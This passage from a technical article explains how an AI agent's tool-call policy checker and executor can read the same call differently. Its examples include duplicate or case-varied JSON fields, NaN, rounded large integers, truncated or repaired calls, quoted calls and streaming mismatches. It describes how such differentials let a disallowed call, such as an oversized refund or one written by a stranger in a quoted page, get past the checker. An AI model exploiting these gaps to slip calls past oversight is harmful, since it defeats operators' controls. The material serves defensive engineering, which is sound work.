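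All these results assume that inputs can be arbitrarily long. Real tool calls have a maximum size, so their language is finite and every comparison is decidable in principle. This is little help in practice. Lucas and colleagues point out that a table of all the strings in such a language can have more entries than the universe has atoms.

### Grammars on paper and parsers in use

The theorems compare grammars, but most parsers are handwritten programs, and some barely resemble a grammar. Ali and Smith found one that ran the text-search program `grep` to look for a keyword in its input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Momot and colleagues therefore recommend generating parsers from grammars or writing them with libraries that make the code follow the grammar. The team that writes a policy checker can do this for its own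 parser, but it often doesn't control the executor's.

Sassaman and colleagues make a related argument against security monitors, such as software that scans network traffic for attacks. A monitor has to interpret its input the same way as the program it protects. Adding one therefore replaces the problem of recognizing bad input with the problem of showing that two parsers are equivalent, which may also be undecidable. A policy checker is a monitor, so the argument applies to it.

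However, the agreement condition is weaker than full equivalence, because it covers only the inputs that the checker allows. If a checker rejects everything outside a small, simple format, its developers only have to show that the parsers agree on inputs in that format.

Dejector, a 2005 tool for validating database queries, took this approach. It started from PostgreSQL's own grammar and removed every rule that a set of known-good queries did not need. Several similar tools used other grammars for the query language, and Sassaman and colleagues found that none of the tools' developers had proved theirs equivalent to the database's. Dejector avoided introducing a second dialect, but it was tied to one revision of the database's parser.

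### Same strings, different values

Suppose a looser refund format allows the amount to be any string of one or more digits, including leading zeros. The format is regular, so an algorithm can confirm that the checker and the executor accept the same strings. But the checker follows an old programming convention that treats numbers with a leading zero as base eight. It reads `0144` as 100, which is within the limit. The executor reads the same digits in base ten and pays $144.

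Equality of languages means only that *g*(*b*) = ⊥ exactly when *e*(*b*) = ⊥. When both components accept an input, they can still return different values. The refund grammar above prevents this particular mismatch by excluding leading zeros.

Comparing parse trees gets closer to what the checker needs. Two grammars are *structurally equivalent* if they accept the same strings and build trees of the same shape for each string. An algorithm can decide this for all context-free grammars, even though none can decide the seemingly easier question of whether two of them accept the same strings. Ali and Smith explain why by adding a pair of new bracket symbols around the right-hand side of every rule, so that `order = letter digit digit` becomes `order = [ letter digit digit ]`. The brackets in each string show the shape of its tree, so a parser doesn't have to guess it. This makes the bracketed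 grammars deterministic, and an algorithm can decide whether they accept the same strings.

This test can raise false alarms. One grammar may build a list from the left and another from the right, which gives different trees for the same list. The test also misses differences in what a tree means. For example, both components can build the same tree of four digits for `0144` but interpret it differently.

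Ali and Smith describe a case at GitLab, a platform for hosting code. A proxy rewrote all web requests of one type before passing them to a server. The server applied an optional header that changes a request's type, but the proxy ignored it. Although both programs could divide the request into the same parts, the server acted on a type of request that the proxy should have rewritten. A refund checker has the same weakness if it ignores an optional field, such as a currency, that the executor uses. The remedy is to reject any field the checker does not recognise.

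Ali and Smith suggest including such differences in the analysis by using attribute grammars, which attach a calculation to each rule. A reviewer could then see in the grammar whether a number is read in base eight or base ten. But Lucas and colleagues point out that attribute grammars in their most general form can compute anything a program can, so no algorithm can compare every pair of them. A team can still use them if it keeps the calculations simple.

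### Why a grammar cannot ban repeated names

Rejecting repeated names would have prevented the $1,000 refund in the example with two amounts. But if names can have any length, no context-free grammar can express this rule. A recognizer can store the first name on its stack one letter at a time, but it reads the letters back in reverse order, and reading them erases them. Even if it could compare the first name with the second, it would have no copy left to compare with the third.

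A short proof shows that no deterministic grammar can describe exactly the objects that have two fields with different names. If one did, swapping the "accept" and "reject" answers of its deterministic recognizer on two-field objects would give a recognizer for those whose names are the same. But that language is not context-free. In any context-free language, each sufficiently long string contains two pieces, within a window of some fixed length *p*, that one can repeat together any number of times without leaving the language. Take an object whose two names are both *p* letters "a" followed by *p* letters "b". No window of length *p* reaches from a block of letters in the first name to the matching block in the second. Repeating the pieces therefore lengthens one block without lengthening the matching one, and the names no longer match.

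Grammars that allow guessing can handle two names, by guessing where they differ, but they fail once there are three.

Banning repeated names takes a few lines of code. The program keeps a set of the names it has seen and rejects the input if a name is already in the set. This check has to run before the parser stores the fields in a dictionary, which keeps only one value for each name and so hides any repetition.

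Barenghi and colleagues chose this method for X.509, the standard format for the certificates that identify websites. The standard defines 17 extensions, which may appear in any order but not more than once. A grammar could enforce the ban on repeats because the list is finite, but it would need more than 2<sup>17</sup> (131,072) rules. So they let their generated parser accept repeated extensions and then ran a short handwritten check on the result.

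A tool with a fixed schema can avoid even that. The refund grammar lists each field once, in a fixed order, so an input with a second amount field is a syntax error.

### Certificate names and message boundaries

The best-known early parser differentials involved the names in X.509 certificates. A certificate authority, the organization that signs a website's certificate, read the site's name as a string with a stated length, so it treated a zero byte in the middle as an ordinary character. Some browsers treated a zero byte as the end of the string, as the C programming language does. The authority checked that the applicant controlled the full name, but the browser accepted the certificate for the part before the zero byte, which could be the name of a payment company. The remedy is to reject any name that contains a zero byte. The same mismatch can occur between a checker written in Python,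 whose strings may contain zero bytes, and an executor written in C.

According to Momot and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the idea of parser differentials demonstrated more than 20 among the certificate-handling libraries of the time.

HTTP caused similar trouble because it has two ways to mark where a request ends, byte counts and chunks. When a proxy and the server behind it disagree about the boundary, the server can treat the leftover bytes as the start of a new request, which the proxy never checked as one. In Farrow's *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (2020), Bratus, a co-founder of LangSec, counts these "desync" flaws among the parser differentials then in the news. A server can prevent them by rejecting any request that uses both methods.

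A byte count is a length field, and no context-free grammar can express "a number followed by that many bytes". LangSec texts differ on whether designers should use length fields. *The Postel Principle Patch* advises against them entirely, whereas Momot and colleagues approve of Protocol Buffers, which depend on them, as long as the format avoids complex inner dependencies. The two cases above favour the more permissive advice. The HTTP problem came from two competing rules for length. In the certificate case, the component that used the length field read the name correctly, while the one that looked for a terminator misread it.

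### Being liberal in what one accepts

Many parsers accept invalid input on purpose. In the 1981 specification of TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, Jon Postel wrote: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." Eric Allman's *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011) explains that the aim was to let as many network programs as possible work together. The principle spread well beyond TCP. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) says that generations of programmers learned from the protocols and servers the principle shaped.

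LangSec proposes replacing the robustness principle with "Be definite about what you accept." A program that tolerates malformed input has to decide what the input means, and two programs may decide differently. Sassaman and colleagues argued in 2011 that the robustness principle improves interoperability but makes parsing less consistent. Some internet engineers reached a similar view. In *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, Thomson (2018) accepts that tolerance helps programs work together but warns that it can damage protocols over time. The Internet Architecture Board later published a version of this document as RFC 9413.

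Others think the critics have misread Postel. A contributor who signs as John reports on the Unix Heritage Society mailing list that, according to people who knew Postel, he meant programs to be liberal where a specification is ambiguous, not to accept input that is plainly wrong. The evidence is second-hand, but this interpretation makes the principle more reasonable.

Even in this milder form, the principle is unsafe for a policy checker. Under the JSON specification, names within an object should be unique but don't have to be, so the input with two amounts is ambiguous rather than plainly wrong. Accepting that input let the $1,000 refund through.

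The executor can remain liberal if the checker is strict, every call passes through the checker, and nothing changes the bytes afterwards. Under these conditions, odd inputs never reach the executor.

Strict parsing is most disruptive where other programs have long accepted invalid input. Barenghi and colleagues ran their parser on about 11 million certificates from web servers and found that 21.5% were syntactically invalid. A browser that adopted their parser unchanged would reject the certificates of many working websites. Seven widely used libraries each accepted between 631,000 and 1,156,000 of the invalid certificates. This tolerance was also dangerous, as the researchers showed by using one of the flaws they found to impersonate a website to two of the libraries.

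An agent's developers are in a better position, since they usually control the format and can ask the model to retry a malformed call. If developers have to tolerate a common mistake, Momot and colleagues advise adding it to the specification with a defined meaning, instead of treating it as an exception in one parser. Both components can then implement the same rule.

### Powerful grammars or careless meanings?

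These theorems may not address the main cause of parser differentials. Ali and Smith sorted 18 examples by root cause, and none of their eight categories is an overly powerful grammar. The categories include ordinary programming bugs, disagreement about where a field ends, different ways of normalising an address, and repeated names. They conclude that "merely looking at the Chomsky hierarchy is not enough". In LangSec's own evidence, Momot and colleagues likewise attributed none of the 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities to a language beyond deterministic context-free.

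Neither study can establish what causes most differentials. Ali and Smith chose their examples to illustrate kinds of error and limited the number in each category, so their counts do not show how common each kind is. The OpenSSL survey covers one library and includes many bugs that were not differentials.

Momot and colleagues also argue that complexity can contribute to a bug that looks like simple carelessness. Their example is a flaw in Adobe Reader, which wrote data from a compressed image without checking the write position. The image format lets the input change that position, which makes the format context-sensitive. In their view, this made the code hard to reason about and the missing check easy to overlook. The explanation is plausible, but programmers can also forget checks when handling simple formats.

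The objection mostly concerns the advice to keep grammars simple and does little to weaken LangSec's other advice, such as recognizing the whole input before acting on it and leaving nothing in the specification undefined. Momot and colleagues themselves list differing interpretations as a separate error, which can occur "whether or not an input language is complex".

A simple grammar for a tool-call format is therefore useful but not sufficient. With one, an algorithm can determine which strings both the checker and the executor accept. The format's designers still have to specify the value of each accepted string, including the base of a number, the unit of an amount and the effect of a missing field. They then have to compare the values that the two actually return.

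## Extracting the call from the model's text

The checker and the executor usually both use the fields that the inference server extracts from the model's text, so an extraction error affects both. If the server drops half of a file's content, the checker approves the remaining half and the executor writes it. The agreement condition still holds, even though the executed call differs from the one the model generated.

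The checked call can differ from the executed call when another component reads the raw text separately. For example, a monitor might scan the model's output for forbidden calls, or a gateway might check the streamed version of a reply while the executor acts on the complete version.

### How models mark a call

Developers train their models to write calls in a particular format. LightLLM's *Function Calling* and vLLM's documentation show several kinds:

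| Format | What the model writes | Example models |
|---|---|---|
| JSON between tags | An opening tag, a JSON object with the tool's name and arguments, and a closing tag | Hermes, Qwen2.5 |
| JSON after a marker | One marker, then a JSON object or list | Mistral, some Llama models |
| Python-like | `[refund(order_id='A17', amount=10)]` | Other Llama models |
| XML-like | A pair of tags around each argument, with the value as plain text between them | Qwen3-Coder, GLM |
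| Harmony | A message addressed to the tool | gpt-oss |

Harmony, the format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, divides a reply into channels. According to OpenAI, calls to the developer's functions must go to the "commentary" channel, which is separate from "analysis" and "final".

Many of the markers are *special tokens*. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and a special token is one reserved for control. If a file contains the same characters as a marker, the model can reproduce them in ordinary tokens. A parser that works on tokens can tell these characters from a real marker, but after the server converts the output to text, the two look identical.

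### Matching the parser to the model

Like vLLM, the inference server SGLang leaves the choice of parser to the operator. SGLang's *Tool Parser* documentation lists the choices by model family. The llama.cpp server instead tries to recognise the model's chat template, the script that formats its prompts. If it doesn't recognise the template, it uses a generic format, according to llama.cpp's *Function Calling* guide.

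The correct parser can depend on the model's version as well as its family. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing Dynamo* lists separate parsers for DeepSeek V3, V3.1, V3.2 and V4, because the markers changed between versions.

vLLM's documentation recommends the Hermes parser for Qwen2.5 models, but Qwen2.5-Coder often writes calls without the tags that this parser needs. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) tested this pairing on 200 requests from a standard tool-calling benchmark, and the server extracted no calls. Replacing only the template or only the parser did not help, but replacing both produced 196 parsed calls. In the original configuration, 166 of the replies contained a JSON call, yet the server reported success and returned an empty list of calls. The parser was following its own rules correctly; when Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 replies, they found none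 that it had wrongly rejected under those rules.

Servers also differ in how they handle the same request. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) found that Ollama refused requests with tools for the Phi-3 and Gemma-3 models, while llama.cpp ran the same model files. vLLM refused such requests until the operator enabled tool parsing, and SGLang accepted them but returned the calls as ordinary text.

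A lost call does not break the policy by itself, but the obvious repair can. That repair is to add a fallback parser to the scaffold that looks for calls in the reply's text. Such a parser can work well. An offline one that Wang and Sang tried recovered 97 schema-compliant calls from 100 replies in which the server had found none. But if the checker reads only the server's fields, it misses the calls that the fallback parser finds, and the scaffold runs them unchecked. A team should correct the server's configuration instead, or place the checker after the last parser.

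Mistakes in the prompt can look like parsing failures. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces most of the Kimi K2 model's failed tool calls to prompts that lacked the marker for the start of the model's turn. The specification can also be unclear. yanrui27's *The text I generated using this repository is inconsistent* reports that OpenAI's Harmony code puts the tool's name before the channel, whereas OpenAI's guide puts it after. A parser written for one order will miss calls that use the other.

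### Where the call ends

Suppose a model marks its calls with `[CALL]` and `[/CALL]`, and a user asks it to write a short guide to this format. The model writes:

```
[CALL]{"name": "write_file", "arguments": {"path": "guide.md",
"content": "Put [/CALL] after each call. Never omit it."}}[/CALL]
```

A simple parser searches for the first end tag and takes everything before it:

```
{"name": "write_file", "arguments": {"path": "guide.md",
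"content": "Put 
```

This is not valid JSON, because a string and two objects are still open. If the server uses a strict JSON parser, the parser rejects the text and no file is written. If the server uses a repair library, the library may add a quotation mark and two braces, producing a normal-looking call that writes a file containing only the word "Put".

A proper parser follows the structure of the JSON:

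1. After the opening tag, it expects one complete JSON value and reads the first brace.
2. At the quotation mark before "Put", it enters a string. Only an unescaped quotation mark can end a string, so it reads `[/CALL]` as seven characters of content.
3. The quotation mark after "omit it." ends the string, and the two braces close the arguments and the call.
4. It then looks for the end tag, and rejects the call if anything else comes next.

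| Parser | Content of `guide.md` |
|---|---|
| First end tag, then strict JSON | No file |
| First end tag, then repair | `Put ` |
| Proper parser | `Put [/CALL] after each call. Never omit it.` |

The search pattern in vLLM's *hermes_tool_parser* stops at the first closing tag, as the simple parser does. The fix is to use the JSON to determine where the call ends. llama.cpp has tools for writing such parsers, and its developer guide, *parsing.md*, describes built-in JSON rules that also handle partial input.

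XML-like formats are harder to fix. Each value is unquoted text that ends at a closing tag. Unless the format defines a way to escape that tag, even a careful parser can't distinguish a closing tag inside the value from the one that ends it. A special token makes the end unambiguous if the parser works on tokens and the model uses ordinary tokens to write the marker's text inside a value.

### Calls that the model only quotes

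A model may write out a tool call as an example, perhaps to explain the tool to a user. The server may treat this example as a real call, depending on which parts of the text the parser searches. vLLM's parser for the xLAM models accepts JSON in several places, including code blocks, where a model would normally put an example.

vLLM's Python-like parser avoids some of this confusion by requiring that a reply contain either text or calls, but not both. vLLM explains that developers have not agreed on markers for the start and end of such calls, and that the Llama 3.2 models write none. Harmony's channels offer a cleaner separation. SGLang's parser for gpt-oss filters out the analysis channel, so a call that the model merely considers there should not run.

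If the checker receives a call that the model was only quoting, the policy still applies to it. But the model may be quoting a web page or an email, and the policy might permit a call that a stranger wrote. A server can reduce this risk by accepting calls only in one designated part of the reply, after a special token.

### Cut-off text and repaired JSON

Some parsers tolerate a reply that stops in the middle of a call. If the closing tag is missing, vLLM's Hermes parser takes all the text after the opening tag. vllm-mlx's *harmony tool parser* accepts the end of the text as the end of a call. This is harmless when only the tag is missing, and strict JSON parsing catches most other cases because an incomplete object lacks its final brace.

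Repair removes that protection. Suppose a model is writing a call to delete a folder, and the reply stops here:

```
{"path": "/srv/shop/tmp
```

If a tool call is cut off partway through the path `/srv/shop/tmp/old-orders`, a repair library that closes the string and the object can produce a valid call that deletes more than the model intended. Truncation can also turn an amount of 100 into 10. The library cannot recover the missing characters, so whatever it returns is a guess.

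A checker that receives the repaired call can at least evaluate what will run. If the checker and the executor repair the text with different libraries, one might close an unfinished string while the other drops the whole field, so the checked call would differ from the executed one. It is safest to discard any call from a reply that ended early and prompt the model again. Parsers for partial JSON are still useful for streaming, and EasyDeL, another library for running models, includes one in its Hermes parser. But an executor should act only on a complete call.

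### Streaming and complete replies

Servers often have one parser for streamed replies and another for complete ones, and the two can disagree. Until May 2026, vLLM's parser for complete GLM replies removed spaces from the start and end of text arguments, while its streaming parser kept them. *Preserve leading/trailing whitespace in GLM non-streaming tool parser* (rishaps, 2026) fixed this. Before the fix, a code-editing tool could receive `    indented code    ` from the streaming parser and `indented code` from the other. That can change what a Python program does, because indentation is part of Python's syntax.

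A reviewer of the fix believed the parser still failed to recognise text fields that may also be null. vLLM's guidance for strict mode recommends this type for optional fields, so developers who followed it may still have encountered the old behaviour in those fields.

A streaming parser has to send parts of a call before it has received the rest. If a later character makes the call malformed, the parser has already sent the earlier parts. The checker should therefore wait for the complete call, and the executor should receive the object that the checker approved rather than reassemble the stream itself.

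### Several calls in one reply

When a model makes several calls at once, a streaming server labels each fragment with an index so that the client can join the right pieces. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, describe a bug in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers. When it relayed streams from Ollama, it labelled every call with index 0. The client then joined the arguments of separate calls:

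```
{"path": "a.rs"}{"path": "b.rs"}
```

The client saved this text in the conversation history, and an error appeared only on the next turn. LiteLLM's developers fixed the bug by keeping a running count across the stream. A strict parser rejects the joined text, but one that stops after the first complete object would run one call and silently drop the other.

Results also need labels, so the scaffold normally attaches each call's identifier to its result. Suppose the model requests refunds for orders A17 and B52, and only the first succeeds. If the scaffold swaps the results, the model may retry A17, and the shop would then pay that refund twice. Each payment is within the $100 limit, so a checker that judges each call separately allows both.

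Servers differ in how strictly they check identifiers. Modular's server rejects a request if a result has an unknown identifier or if some results are missing, according to its *Function calling* guide. Mistral's original template requires identifiers of exactly nine digits. vLLM generates longer ones, so it provides a modified template that keeps only the last nine digits. Shortening identifiers can make two of them the same, although this is unlikely if they are random. A scaffold can guard against these errors by requiring unique identifiers and exactly one result for each call.

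### How constrained decoding works

*Constrained decoding* prevents many malformed calls by limiting what the model can write. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe the method as used in XGrammar, an engine that works with vLLM and SGLang. For a refund call, it works as follows:

1. The server compiles the tool's schema into a grammar.
2. The model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary.
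3. The engine finds the tokens that could come next in a valid call and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity.
4. The server converts the scores to probabilities, which makes the probability of every excluded token zero, and picks a token.
5. The engine updates its position in the grammar, and the process repeats from step 2 until the call is complete.

Suppose the text so far is `{"order_id": "A17", "amount": ` and the schema requires an integer. A quotation mark cannot come next, so the model cannot write the amount as text. If *z<sub>t</sub>* is the score of token *t* and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the probability of an allowed token is:

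> exp(*z<sub>t</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*u* ∈ *A*</sub> exp(*z<sub>u</sub>*)

If the model had given 90% to a quotation mark, 6% to `10` and 4% to `50`, masking the quotation mark would raise the last two to 60% and 40%. The mask can therefore force the choice of a token to which the model gave a low probability. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model that would answer "89,000". If the grammar excludes the comma, the model might write 890000 instead.

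Agents usually need to write ordinary text as well as calls, so XGrammar applies a tool's grammar only after a tag that opens a call and returns to free text when the call ends. vLLM's strict mode works the same way, but an operator can turn it off for the whole server, overriding the developer's setting. According to SGLang, forcing a tool call may not work fully with engines other than XGrammar.

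### What the grammar leaves open

Constrained decoding guarantees that the call matches the compiled grammar if the reply ends normally, but the reply's length limit can still cut it off partway through. A limit inside the grammar can be harder to notice. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes an optional limit on free text between tags. When the text reaches that limit, the engine forces the closing tag, so the shortened text looks complete.

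The compiled grammar may also be looser than the schema. A developer might declare a maximum amount of 100, but an engine that ignores that limit will let the model write 1,000. Geng and colleagues tested four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only three categories, but it allowed some invalid output in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 categories and allowed invalid output in one. Guidance's approach is safer for a defender because it visibly refuses a schema instead of silently dropping a rule. XGrammar also has an option to accept fields in any order, which stops it from checking for missing or repeated names.

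Geng and colleagues also tried the engines on thousands of schemas from real software. In this table, "accepted" is the share of schemas that the engine processed without an error, and "valid" is the share of those for which the output matched the schema:

| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Hard GitHub schemas: accepted | Hard GitHub schemas: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
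| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |

OpenAI's strict mode rejected most of the hard schemas but produced valid output for those it accepted. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's engine ran with an OpenAI model, while the others ran with a small Llama model. Many of Outlines' failures were timeouts. The engines have changed since early 2025, so a team should test its own schemas on the version it uses.

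More recent results show that output in the correct format can still be wrong. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave five small models 14 tasks. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs matched the schema, depending on the model, and with constraints all of them did. But on a task that required a web search and an email, the smallest model made only the search call, with or without constraints. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

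Constraints can also change whether a model calls a tool. Tang and Zheng forced small models to make a call on every turn, and some could not stop; one went on for 869 turns. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), restricting the output to a list of valid tool names reduced one model's reliability score from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the model chose a tool when none was suitable. However, Wang and Sang found that strict mode reduced a Llama model's calls to the wrong tool from 22 in 100 tasks to none, and raised the tasks it solved from 44 to 61. Strict mode is worth using for tool calls, provided the model can still respond without making one.

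The guarantee also ends when the model finishes writing. In the file-writing example, a JSON grammar allows `[/CALL]` inside the content because a string can contain it. If the server's parser then ends the call at the first end tag, it truncates a valid call that the same server's grammar engine allowed. A defender should therefore validate the finished arguments against the full schema and keep limits such as the $100 maximum in the policy checker.

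### How these faults appear in logs

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports, found that users often propose safeguards in the software, while developers may attribute the problem to the model. The model's raw output can help settle such disagreements. For example, *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) looked for calls in both the server's fields and the raw text and found none in over 200 queries, which ruled out the parser as the cause of the missing calls.

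Some faults produce a distinctive error message. *Tool call issue with GLM-4.5-Air* shows one from a streaming parser, and a report on GLM-5.2 and the "required" tool setting shows one from a grammar engine. Most of the other signs are visible only if the server saves the raw text next to the parsed call:

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Parser does not match the model | A successful response with an empty list of calls, but a call in the reply's text |
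| llama.cpp does not recognise the template | "Chat format: Generic" |
| Server refuses requests with tools | Status 400 on the server, and a generic error message recorded as the model's reply |
| End marker inside an argument | A JSON error at the marker, or the rest of the argument in the text shown to the user |
| Server runs a quoted call | The raw text has the call inside a code block or the model's reasoning |
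| Reply cut short | A stop reason of "length", or an opening tag without a closing one |
| Repair library changes the call | Parsed arguments contain values or closing characters that the raw text lacks |
| Streaming and complete parsers disagree | The same raw text gives different arguments when replayed through each |
| Streaming parser fails | "Error trying to handle streaming tool call" |
| Gateway merges separate calls | Two JSON objects in one argument string, often with an error on the next turn |
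| Scaffold mismatches results | A missing, unknown or repeated call identifier |
| Grammar engine fails | "Failed to advance FSM for request", or a request that never finishes |
| Grammar omits a schema rule | Arguments fail an ordinary schema validator although strict mode is on |

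## Reading the arguments: JSON rules and schema coercion

After the inference server extracts a tool call from the model's output, the arguments are usually still JSON text. A component that needs them parses the text into names and values, then often converts the values to the types the tool declares. The JSON standard leaves several parsing choices to each parser, and no common standard governs type conversion. A checker and an executor can therefore read the same text and get different values.

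### What the JSON standard leaves open

Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, sets out the internet standard for JSON, RFC 8259. It says the names in an object "SHOULD be unique", which in such standards is a recommendation that software may depart from for good reason, rather than a requirement, which would be marked MUST. When names repeat, Bray describes the receiving software's behaviour as unpredictable: many parsers return only the last value, others report an error, and some return every pair.

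RFC 7493 defines a stricter subset, I-JSON (short for "Internet JSON"). Bray (2015), in *The I-JSON Message Format*, turned much of the advice about compatibility into requirements, so that a receiver could reject messages that ignore it. The two standards treat the main trouble spots as follows:

| Point | RFC 8259 | I-JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated names | Discouraged, with unpredictable results | Forbidden |
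| `amount` and `Amount` | Different names | Different names |
| Whole numbers beyond 2<sup>53</sup> − 1 | Valid, but receivers may lose digits | Discouraged; send them as text if they must be exact |
| `NaN` and `Infinity` | Not valid, but a parser may accept them as an extension | Not valid |
| Escaped characters | Any character in a string may be escaped | The same, and names count as repeated if they match after decoding |

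RFC 8259 also requires a parser to accept every text that fits the JSON grammar, including an object with a repeated name. A policy checker can still deny a call that is valid JSON without breaking the standard, and I-JSON explicitly permits receivers to do so.

The wording on repeated names is unlikely to change soon. In October 2025, a reader reported that it contradicts ECMA-404, a parallel JSON standard that places no restrictions on names. The standards body rejected the report the next day, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025).

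### The refund call in three languages

Python and JavaScript each come with one JSON parser, and Go comes with two. In August, Go (2026) added a stricter package, `encoding/json/v2`, to its standard library, while the original package kept its old behaviour. The table below shows what each parser returns by default for six versions of the refund arguments, leaving out the order number. The Go columns assume the program declares its fields in advance, with `amount` as a whole number.

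| Arguments | Python | JavaScript | Go, original | Go, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"amount": 10, "amount": 1000` | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | Error |
| `"amount": 10, "Amount": 1000` | 10, and a separate `Amount` | 10, and a separate `Amount` | 1000 | 10 |
| `"amount": 10.0` | 10.0, a decimal | 10 | Error | Error |
| `"amount": NaN` | Not a number | Error | Error | Error |
| `"amount": 9007199254740993` | Exact | 9007199254740992 | Exact | Exact |
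| `"amount": 10, "currency": "EUR"` | Keeps `currency` | Keeps `currency` | Drops `currency` | Drops `currency` |

Python's *json* documents two departures from strict JSON: the parser accepts `NaN` and `Infinity`, and it silently keeps only the last copy of a repeated name. JavaScript's standard forbids its parser from extending the JSON grammar, but it also requires a later copy of a name to overwrite an earlier one. read262's *The JSON Object* reproduces the overwriting rule, as does an older edition of the standard at Microsoft's *parse ( text [ , reviver ] )*.

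The example with `amount` and `Amount` is harder to catch because its names are different, so it satisfies I-JSON. Bray writes that all software will read the same values from an object with unique names. Go's original JSON package is an exception because it ignores letter case when it fills declared fields. Both names therefore refer to the same field, and the later value replaces the earlier one. Go's *Package json* acknowledges that this can make Go read an object differently from most other parsers. If the executor uses this package, the checker has to enforce I-JSON and also reject any name that doesn't exactly match one the tool declares.

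Go's developers took years to change the default. On Go's issue tracker in 2016, a maintainer acknowledged the security implications but doubted that they should determine how the parser behaved, since the documentation clearly described that behaviour. By September 2025, the developers had concluded that the default should "err on the side of safety and reject duplicate names". Existing programs keep the old behaviour until someone changes them.

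Moving a system from one package to the other can itself create a parser differential. If the checker moves first, it reads 10 from the example above while the old executor still reads 1,000. If the executor moves first, the same thing happens when the two values are swapped:

```
{"order_id": "A17", "amount": 1000, "Amount": 10}
```

The old checker keeps the later value, 10, while the new executor takes the exact match, 1,000. Moving both components to v2 at the same time avoids this mismatch. Turning on v2's option to reject undeclared names in whichever component moves first also avoids it, because that component then rejects both inputs. Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* describes a tool that runs both packages on live traffic, reports any differences and returns the old result. The tool can reveal accidental disagreements during a migration, but only for inputs that someone has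 sent.

### Numbers that change or escape comparison

JavaScript stores ordinary numbers as doubles, a 64-bit format with 53 bits of precision. A double can hold every whole number up to 2<sup>53</sup>, but just beyond that it can hold only the even ones. The number 9,007,199,254,740,993 in the table is 2<sup>53</sup> + 1, so JavaScript rounds it to 2<sup>53</sup>.

Refund amounts never get that large, but identifiers can. Suppose a customer owns order 9007199254740992 and requests a refund for order 9007199254740993. A JavaScript checker would round the requested number to 9007199254740992, find that the customer owns that order, and allow the refund. A Python executor would keep the exact number and refund order 9007199254740993, which belongs to someone else. The request need not be malicious, since any shop that issues consecutive 64-bit identifiers this large will have adjacent orders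 whose numbers round to the same value.

Even two Go programs can decode the same large integer differently. Go keeps every digit when the program declares an integer field, but uses a double, which can round the number, when the program doesn't specify a type. A general-purpose gateway often leaves the type unspecified because it doesn't know each tool's fields in advance.

The simplest remedy is to send identifiers as strings, as the refund tool does with `"A17"`. Bray recommends this for any number that needs more precision than a double provides. MDN's *JSON.parse()* gives the same advice and adds that JavaScript developers can instead supply a function that receives each number's original digits and builds an exact value from them. Where neither is possible, the checker should reject whole numbers outside the range from −(2<sup>53</sup> − 1) to 2<sup>53</sup> − 1.

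`NaN` ("not a number") causes a different problem, because whether it is greater or less than any number is always false. These two rules look equivalent:

```
deny if amount > 100
allow only if amount <= 100
```

The two checks give the same answer for every real number. For `NaN`, the first doesn't deny the call and the second doesn't allow it. The second is the safer way to write a limit because an unexpected value fails the test. An executor that uses a JavaScript or Go parser rejects the text, while one that uses a Python parser accepts it and passes the value to the payment code.

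Python developers can make the parser stricter with two optional functions. One receives all the pairs in an object before Python discards any, and the other receives the three words that aren't valid JSON:

```
def unique(pairs):
    result = dict(pairs)
    if len(result) != len(pairs):
        raise ValueError("repeated name")
    return result

def refuse(word):
    raise ValueError(word)

args = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=unique,
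                  parse_constant=refuse)
```

This code still lets `1E400` through. The number fits the JSON grammar but is too large for a double, so Python converts it to infinity without calling `refuse`. An upper limit on the amount would catch infinity, but a rule with only a lower limit would accept it, so the checker should test that each number is finite.

JavaScript's built-in parser, `JSON.parse`, gives developers no way to detect repeated names in an object. They can supply a function, but it runs after parsing, when the earlier copies are already gone. To detect repeated names, a checker written in JavaScript needs a different parser or a separate pass over the text before it calls `JSON.parse`.

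### Escapes and searches of raw text

A JSON string can represent any character with an escape, such as a backslash, the letter `u` and the character's four-digit code. In Bray's example, `"a\\b"` and `"a\u005Cb"` both stand for the letter a, a backslash and the letter b. A program that compares the two texts without decoding them will wrongly treat them as different strings.

Some security filters search the raw text of a call for forbidden words or file names, which is quick and requires no knowledge of the tool. The executor decodes JSON escapes before it uses the arguments, so it may use a forbidden name that the filter didn't find. Running the filter on the parsed value fixes this. A check for repeated names in a JSON object must also compare them after decoding. Python's hook does this because it receives decoded names.

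Decoding can also turn different strings into the same string. Go's original JSON package replaces invalid bytes in a string with a standard replacement character. If two customer references differ only in an invalid byte, they become identical, and a checker may look up the wrong customer's records. Go's documentation describes this as a form of data corruption, and v2 rejects such input.

Characters outside the basic Unicode range cause a similar problem. JSON escapes each one as two halves, and a library that cuts a string between them can leave half a character behind. RFC 8259's grammar allows this and Python's parser accepts it, but Bray warns that other software may report a different length for the string or crash. I-JSON forbids it, and a checker can reject it with little downside because no legitimate text contains half a character.

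### CouchDB and the MCP Go SDK

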